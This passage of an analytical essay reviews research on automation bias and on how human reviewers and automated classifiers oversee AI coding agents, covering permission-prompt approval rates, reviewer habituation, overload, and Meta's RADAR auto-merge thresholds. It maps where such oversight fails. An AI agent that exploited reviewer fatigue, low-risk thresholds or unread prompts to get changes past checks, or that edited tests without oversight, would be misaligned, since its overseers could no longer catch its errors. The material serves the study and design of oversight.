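Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table has no results for readings made without advice, and part of each gap between right and wrong advice exists because right advice improved accuracy. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and users would probably stop trusting a clinical system that was wrong in 30% of cases.

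An automated tool can also mislead people when it flags nothing. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result matches the omission errors in the flight simulator. So when an automated code reviewer leaves no comments, people may miss a fault that they would have found without it.

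Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all the harm came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

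All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not fully protect them from automation bias, but because all of them had it, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

People can also fail to benefit from automated advice when it is right. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why doctors using the model did worse than the model alone.

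### Programmers with wrong advice from AI

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion that a language model had written, and judged whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions were wrong.

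The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, and they were about equally confident in both. Experience made no measurable difference. They did worst on a function that lists the items two lists have in common. Its wrong assertion rejected some correct answers if an item appeared twice in the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Programmers spent less time on the wrong assertions they accepted, an average of 97 seconds, than on those they caught, an average of 123 seconds.

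Reviewers become reluctant to object when errors are rare because most of their objections are wrong. At these rates, reviewers of the hypothetical company's 10,000 changes would stop 49 of the 100 harmful ones but also reject about 2,580 of the 9,900 good ones, so only one objection in 54 would be right. Few teams would tolerate that for long. Under that pressure, which the programmers in the experiment did not face, reviewers would learn to object less often and would then miss more of the harmful changes.

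An AI code review may steer people's attention without improving what they find. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the lines it flagged. According to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the ChatGPT review led them to report more minor issues but didn't save them time or help them find more serious ones. A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already pointed out every problem.

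Labelling code as AI-assisted doesn't seem to make reviewers more suspicious, at least where AI is familiar. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A label saying that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or on how many comments they left. Some engineers left no comments even on the buggy code, until the researchers made at least one comment compulsory. The study didn't report how many bugs the engineers found, so it can't show whether the label affected that number.

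### Whether a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer adds little if both people miss the same errors. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether pairs do better than individuals. They had 48 students use a flight simulator alone and another 96 use it in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments.

The pairs did no better. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed events independently at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots had multiplication problems to solve, which may have distracted them, but code reviewers have other work too. In a companion study, automation bias persisted in two-person crews of real pilots.

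Both members of a pair watched the same screen and received the same announcements, so when no announcement came, both could assume that nothing was wrong. People may also put in less effort when someone else shares the job. Skitka's report cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes of light made more than twice as many errors in groups as they did alone.

In code review, the second reviewer often sees that the first has already approved, which is a kind of advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. The author's rank can also sway people. Butler and colleagues found that engineers rated identical code as better and more secure when it was labeled as a principal engineer's work rather than a junior engineer's.

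A second reviewer is therefore likely to add the most if they reach a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's, or if they check something different. At the shop, one person could read the code while another searches the company's reports for the orders column.

### Telling people to be careful

Many of the simplest remedies have failed. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka and colleagues told some students that they must check every instruction against the instruments, and displayed the word "Verify" beside each instruction for half of all participants. Neither measure reliably reduced errors.

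Explaining automation bias worked better. Students who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training. They missed just as many unannounced events, perhaps because people have something definite to check only when they receive an instruction.

People may learn more from seeing an automated aid fail than from being warned that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen it give wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the relevant information. A software team could do the same by having new reviewers work through the agent's past mistakes. However, Alberdi and colleagues, writing about medical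 alerting systems, argue that training does not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance.

Evidence is mixed on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say so. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites another flight-simulator experiment in which holding participants responsible for overall performance or accurate decisions reduced automation bias. People may need to be answerable for the quality of the decision, and putting their name on an approval form does not ensure that they are.

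### Changing how people see the advice

Another approach is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people stop and think, such as having them ask for the advice, in a study of 199 people. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the AI's answer and explanation at once, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

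Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also lead people to reject good advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Having reviewers decide first may still be worthwhile for a rare deletion from a production database, where an unnecessary objection wastes an hour and a missed error could destroy the data. It would not be worthwhile for formatting edits.

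Explanations are a less promising remedy. Kaufman and colleagues gave some programmers a comment describing the assertion, and even accurate comments didn't significantly improve their judgments. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than complete comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment. An agent's summary of its own pull request can easily be incomplete in this way.

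A warning from a separate source helped doctors in a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

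The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light is probably more useful for change approval, because it shows reviewers where to look more closely. But a green light could falsely reassure them when all three models make the same error.

### Planting known errors

Airports use software to keep baggage screeners alert by inserting the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then telling the screener whether they caught it. This raises the share of bags that appear to contain a weapon and gives screeners feedback that real searches rarely provide.

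In 2007 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback kept people's standards for reporting a target at a better level when they returned to a long run without feedback in which targets were rare. Several other attempts to make people more willing to report rare targets had failed.

Bainbridge warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted changes can avoid this if reviewers know that the company adds them and learn straight away which ones were tests. To raise the share of harmful changes from 1% to 10%, a company would have to add 100 planted changes to every 1,000 real ones, or use a smaller number in short practice sessions. The planted faults must also resemble real ones, because practising on obvious deletions may not make reviewers any better at questioning subtler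 changes, such as a shortened backup period.

### From cockpits and clinics to code

When the advice in these studies was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got about a fifth of cases right and clinicians reading heart tracings got three-quarters right, with the other groups in between. The 50% detection rate assumed earlier for careful, selective review is within that range, but a much lower rate would be too. The experiments are better evidence that reviewers will miss many errors than for any specific miss rate. Anthropic's paid testers did worse than any of these groups, stopping 13.6% of dangerous commands.

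Code reviewers have some advantages over the students in the flight simulator, who had ten seconds to notice a gauge in the red zone. A reviewer can spend an hour on a pull request, run the code and ask a colleague. Tests can also reveal hidden errors. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave 917 programming students AI-written code, much of it with deliberately planted bugs. The researchers had warned the students to expect mistakes, and the software showed them when a test failed. After meeting a planted bug, students often edited the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed than after a failure caused by their own prompts. But these students already knew from the failing test that something was wrong, while reviewers usually have to discover that themselves.

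Other differences suggest reviewers will do worse. Advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and in half of the assertions Kaufman and colleagues used. Harmful changes are probably much rarer in practice, which should make people less ready to object. Participants also knew they were in a study, and most had no deadline of their own to meet.

The kind of change probably matters too. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps clinicians more when it points to a spot they can quickly inspect than when it offers a conclusion that takes as much reasoning to check as to reach. A warning about one line of code resembles the first case, while an agent's plan for restructuring a database is closer to the second, so reviewers may be worst at catching errors in the changes that most need their judgment.

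There is still little direct evidence about software. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects of AI-authored pull requests that researchers need to study in controlled experiments. The existing experiments also made errors easier to detect by giving participants the information they needed. The students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the faulty aid, and the programmers who judged assertions could see the whole function. The shop's reviewer, by contrast, could read every line of the pull request carefully and find no mention of the tax report.

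## What repetition and volume do to reviewers

In most of the experiments described so far, each person made between ten and a hundred judgments. A developer working with an agent can face that many in a day, nearly all of them about harmless requests. Repetition may dull a reviewer's attention, and volume may leave even an attentive reviewer too little time. The best evidence on repetition comes from permission prompts, and on volume from pull requests.

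### One dangerous prompt among many

Anthropic published the largest direct test in August 2026. A research vendor recruited and paid 1,053 professional testers, who answered permission prompts while working on a coding task in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring.

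Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier, the second model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
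| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If testers had been equally good at spotting every command, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the classifier let through, but they refused only six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, so a person may not catch much of what an automated reviewer misses. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If most of the 116 misses involved the same few commands, this comparison rests on very few examples.

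Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would explain this decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may also reach the fiftieth sooner, which would put more people who were careless from the start in the later group.

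Even if habituation explains the whole decline, it accounts for a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, so keeping reviewers that fresh all day would still let most of those commands through.

Developers might do better on their own projects, because the testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. Some testers may have noticed the danger but assumed that the test environment was disposable. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real work may look ordinary. Anthropic also sells the alternative that performed better. In its announcement, it doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which would help show whether they couldn't recognise danger or were just reluctant to refuse anything. Outside researchers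 could repeat the test with developers on their own projects, since changing only the displayed text puts nobody's data at risk.

### Rejected plans and standing permissions

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, and they probably do. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how often users detect harm, because a user may reject a plan for leaving out a step, choosing the wrong software library or covering more than the user wanted. Rejection is also a normal way to revise a plan.

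*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. If people reject plans for similar reasons, most of the 39% has little to do with safety. The shop's engineer might reject the plan to delete the orders column because it included no tests, then approve a revised plan that had tests but still destroyed the data used in the tax report.

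Many users stop some or all of the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had given the agent standing permission to run some shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of these users may have been working in an isolated environment, where skipping prompts is reasonable.

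*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to judge the request (a few reports involved both). In most of these cases, then, the user had no prompt to misread. The reports can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because they leave out sessions that ended well.

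Developers who review code carefully may still approve prompts without reading them closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't report reviewing more carefully either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. The data are self-reported by volunteers, so they don't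 show that awareness makes people careless, but they give little reason to expect that telling developers about past incidents will make them review actions more closely.

### Lessons from security warnings and drug alerts

Research on computer security warnings suggests how people might habituate to prompts. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at these warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning.

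Hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions has a similar problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of the overrides were correct because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but clinicians who see many such alerts learn to expect that the next one won't matter either.

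In a study of alert fatigue, Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, especially when the alerts were repeats for the same patient. Workload by itself had no detectable effect. If permission prompts work the same way, removing repeated prompts would help more than giving a developer fewer projects.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time, and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines more than growing trust. A company that widens an agent's permissions because users always approve its requests could be mistaking their fatigue for evidence that the agent is safe.

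### Rising approval, fewer comments

In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues looked for habituation in code review. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub over seven months of 2025, and sorted their 11,429 reviews into ten groups by how many such reviews the reviewer had already done.

| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
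|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. In the later half, 52% of reviewers approved more often and 28% approved less often.

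The pattern is consistent with both habituation and justified trust. Suppose a reviewer approves 28 of the first 100 pull requests and 42 of the latest 100. If the agent improved, and 28 of the first group and 42 of the second deserved approval, the reviewer may have made no mistakes. If only 28 in each group deserved approval, at least 14 of the later approvals were wrong. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could distinguish these cases.

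The researchers favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of how closely someone inspects code, because a careful reviewer has less to say about better code and an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes. Justified trust could therefore also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

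Other results make it less likely that approval rose simply because the agents improved. Better agents should have raised everyone's approval rate at about the same time, but the rise followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and reviewers didn't become more lenient in general. In January 2025, they approved 30.7% of agent-written pull requests and 37.8% of human-written ones in the same repositories. By June, their approval rate was ten percentage points higher for the agents' work.

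Reviewers could still have had good reasons for approving more. Many people who review an agent's pull request also asked for it, and with practice they may learn which tasks to give the agent and how to describe them. The pull requests they see would then improve even if the agent didn't change.

The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading, but they couldn't confirm this because they could measure only the total of waiting and reading time.

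However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which has newer data, found that human review of agent-written pull requests became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests in its GitHub sample had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Both findings could be true, since more changes may get a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely.

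Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the trends depend on what counts as review. In their data, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

### A company that doubled its reviewers' load

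*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

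The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with substantive review, in which a person wrote at least one comment, fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Because percentages don't show how much work people were still doing, the table applies them to a company that starts with 100 pull requests and ten reviewers.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
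|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Pull requests a person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| Pull requests with no human review | 11 | about 100 |

Substantive reviews per reviewer rose only from about 3.9 to 4.3, while silent approvals per reviewer nearly doubled. He and colleagues found the same pattern in the median reviewer, who commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved most of the extra work without comment, which looks more like a shortage of time than fading attention.

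Reviewers also don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

Despite all this, the revert rate stayed roughly flat. That is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a narrow measure of harm, because developers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Developers at the company may have repaired more faults with new code. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, though they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging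 AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

The number of failures can also grow while the percentage stays flat. By the same estimates, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, but their share of pull requests didn't rise because the number of pull requests grew faster. Customers are affected by the number of failures, whatever share of changes they represent. Like DORA's failure rate, the revert rate also doesn't measure severity.

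The lost human review may still have been useful, even though reverts stayed flat. Automated reviewers spread through the company over the same period and may have caught faults that people would otherwise have found. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the lost review had been useless or automated reviewers had made up for it, because the company didn't randomly assign changes to human or automated review.

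### What reviewers say about AI code

Reviewers say they are harder on AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners, of whom 64.9% said they had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

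*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which appears to draw on the same survey, reports similar caution about particular kinds of change. If the tests passed, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a human-written reorganisation of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged without further explanation, but only 19.7% would if AI had written it. The questionnaire always asked about the human-written version first, which may have encouraged stricter answers about the AI version.

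These answers are hard to reconcile with rising approval rates, especially because the survey recruited some of its participants from the collection of agent-written pull requests that Yu and colleagues analysed. The survey gives little support to the explanation that scepticism fades with experience, since participants who had reviewed many AI-written pull requests were almost as distrustful as those who had reviewed few. However, reviewers did approve agents' work less often than people's in January 2025, which is consistent with that explanation.

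More likely, people sincerely hold a standard they don't always have time to apply. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 47% said that since the arrival of AI-assisted coding their reviews more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Reviewing left 56% feeling more drained than before, and 42% felt pressure to review faster more often, compared with 13% who felt it less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of those invited took part, and people with complaints may have been more willing to respond.

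Reviewers' limited understanding of AI-generated changes also seems to be part of the problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a smaller survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the second finding.

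If these accounts are right, urging reviewers to be more suspicious would do little. They already distrust AI-written code, and labelling it made no detectable difference in the experiment with Microsoft engineers.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The most common proposal is to show people fewer prompts. A sandbox does this, though Anthropic notes that each new capability then needs configuring. None of the studies described here reduced the number of prompts and then measured whether people caught more of the dangerous ones. Given the early-session figure of 17% in Anthropic's study, the gain could be modest. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) compared a different way of asking for consent with ordinary prompts, but its 16 participants are too few to show whether people would miss fewer rare dangers.

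Varying a prompt's appearance has better support, though only from research on security warnings. Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated more slowly to warnings whose appearance varied. A new colour or layout may get a developer to look at a command, but it won't help them understand what the command does.

For that, the prompt would have to show the action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* criticises prompts that display a command without saying which files it will change, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. Having something concrete to examine may have helped them, but careful developers may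 also be more likely to inspect comparisons.

Teams short of reviewing time have tried to send some of the work back to authors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that 66.5% of survey respondents wanted an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they started reading, and 51% were more likely to postpone or skip very large ones that the author hadn't divided into clear parts. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues also rated moving work to authors among the most helpful strategies. Both surveys recorded opinions and didn't measure whether these practices helped reviewers catch more faults.

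Adding an AI reviewer doesn't seem to relieve the pressure by itself. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. Overloaded developers may be the most likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that the tools made it harder to keep up.

Yu and colleagues propose three measures against habituation, but tested none of them: rotating reviewers, auditing anyone who approves a long run of agent-written changes, and showing reviewers changes in their approval rates alongside data on later defects. Rotation would work only if reviewers lost the habit while away from agents' pull requests, which is unlikely at a company where agents write most of the code. It could also replace the one colleague who knows about the tax report with someone who doesn't.

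Auditing reviewers for long approval streaks would flag many careful people. If 3% of changes deserve rejection, a perfect reviewer has about a one-in-five chance of approving the next 50 in a row. Auditors would have to re-examine some of the approved changes to tell whether the streak was deserved. Adding a change with a known fault to the queue would be quicker. A reviewer who approves 50 ordinary changes and rejects the planted one is probably still reading.

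## What happens when the risk threshold moves

If reviewers have a fairly fixed capacity for careful work, a company can protect it by sending them fewer changes. Meta does this with a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges low-risk changes without waiting for a person's approval. In May 2026, Adams and colleagues described how RADAR works and what happened after Meta made more changes eligible for it.

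### How RADAR chooses which changes skip review

RADAR first checks where a change came from, because Meta sets different conditions for each source.

| Source of the change | Condition on the source | Default risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A program that makes one fixed kind of edit | Meta has approved the program | None |
| A program that uses a language model to write each edit | Meta has vetted its configuration | P20 |
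| A runbook (stored instructions for RACER, Meta's coding agent) | No incidents in 60 days, few reverts and few rejections | P20, or P50 for trusted runbooks |
| A human author | An eligible role and an on-call team | P5 |

The thresholds are percentiles of the Diff Risk Score, Meta's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident. P5 lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20% and P50 the lowest half. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold so far that the score effectively no longer blocks changes from bots. It relies on the later checks instead.

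Some changes need human review regardless of their risk score. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to Sarbanes-Oxley financial controls, and anything that requires additional reviews under another policy. Meta bars certain runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas. It also bars runbooks with "test" in their names so that agents don't change tests without human oversight.

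Next, a language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as reformatting or added logging, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any warning sign, such as a likely bug or an exposed password, sends the change to a person. Changes from the fixed-edit programs skip both the score and this model, because Meta has already examined what those programs do.

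An agent's change that passes every check merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. Human authors first learn from RADAR whether they can merge now and have a colleague review the change later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to determine whether the later review can be waived too.

### From the safest quarter to the safest half

Meta relaxed RADAR's threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, which doubled the share of changes with a low enough score. The approval rate then reached 60.31%. In total, RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The revert rate for the changes it reviewed was one third that of other changes, and the incident rate was one fiftieth.

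Adams and colleagues conclude that moving the threshold increased automatic approvals without making production less safe. But they don't give the approval rate before the move, so the 60.31% figure doesn't show how much the move added. The two safety ratios also combine changes from before and after the move. If most of the 535,290 changes came before it, a worse record afterwards would barely change the combined ratios. A proper test would separately report the incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, the ones the move affected.

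The ratios also count all the changes RADAR reviewed, although it merged only 62% of them. If all the incidents came from changes that RADAR merged, the incident rate per merged change would still be only about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

The paper reports that the median time from publishing a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower with RADAR than with human review, which can't be literally true because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Human-reviewed changes may have taken 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's median about 77% lower. If they took 3.3 times as long, it would be about 70% lower. The paper also reports a 35% fall in the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review.

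### Safer changes have fewer incidents anyway

RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so they should have fewer incidents than the rest whether or not anyone reviews them. Suppose a company has 50,000 low-risk changes and 50,000 others each month, and people review them all. Then the company stops reviewing the low-risk ones. The table compares the results if those reviews had been preventing no incidents and if they had been preventing half of them.

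| Monthly incidents | Reviews were useless | Reviews prevented half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk changes, with human review | 2 | 1 |
| Low-risk changes, without human review | 2 | 2 |
| Other changes | 100 | 100 |
| Low-risk incident rate compared with the rest | 1/50 | 1/50 |

The company would report one fiftieth in both cases, even though incidents from low-risk changes doubled in one of them. It might still be right to stop, because 50,000 reviews a month were preventing only one incident. But the company can't tell from the ratio which case it is in.

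Meta's earlier research shows that selecting low-risk changes can lower the incident rate even when the review process is the same. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested versions of the Diff Risk Score on past changes, all subject to Meta's usual peer review. With the best version, the lowest-scoring half of changes contained 11.5% of those that caused incidents, so its incident rate was about one eighth of the other half's. RADAR selects further by excluding sensitive code, unproven sources and anything the language model flags as doubtful. This further selection could plausibly account for most of the gap between one eighth and one fiftieth.

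The same problem can make review look harmful. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (2025), Mockus, Abreu and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents. They attribute this to engineers adding reviewers and tests to changes that already worry them.

Adams and colleagues offer some direct evidence that human review would not have helped. Domain experts examined the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is odd, but it seems to mean that a reviewer would not have caught any of them. Experts who know what went wrong usually find a fault more obvious than it was at the time, so this verdict is more persuasive than the opposite verdict would have been.

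That conclusion may be based on very few incidents, though. In Abreu and colleagues' data, 0.17% of changes caused an incident. If changes outside RADAR still cause incidents at that rate, one fiftieth of it would mean about 11 incidents among the 331,720 merged changes. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Reviewers who stopped incident-causing changes at the same rate would miss all 11 about one time in five.

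Meta could settle the question by sending a random share of RADAR-approved changes to human reviewers as well. Because incidents are rare, it would need roughly 700,000 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the incident rate. At RADAR's peak volume of about 25,000 reviews a day, that would take around three months. Smaller companies couldn't run such a trial, but they could compare reverts, which are more common, or plant known faults among the low-risk changes.

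### How many harmful changes the score finds

In Adams and colleagues' example, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Abreu and colleagues measured lower results when they tested the score on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, of which 305 had caused serious incidents.

| Share of changes flagged | Incident-causing changes caught by a simple statistical model | Caught by the best language model |
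|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The simple model used facts about a change, such as how many files it touched, whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents and how experienced its author was. The language model, trained on past changes that had or hadn't caused incidents, read the title, test plan and code. It did almost as well on changes from another part of Meta, where flagging 10% caught 39.4%. Meta may have improved the score since 2023, but without a published test, the 60% is best treated as an example.

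Each step down in the threshold catches fewer harmful changes for the same review effort. Flagging the riskiest 5% of changes catches 26.2% of the harmful ones. Flagging the next 5% adds 16.1 percentage points, and flagging the next 40% adds 46.2. The safest half contains the remaining 11.5%, which is the most that a move to P50 could let through if the score were the only check.

The model still performs much better than Meta's earlier written rules. Before Meta had a model, it asked experts to list the parts of the codebase where changes were most dangerous. Mockus and colleagues calculated that these lists would have flagged 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused incidents, not far above what random selection would catch. A model flagging the same number of changes would have caught 60.8%. Part of the difference is that a list of folders also flags harmless edits to dangerous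 files, such as a corrected comment.

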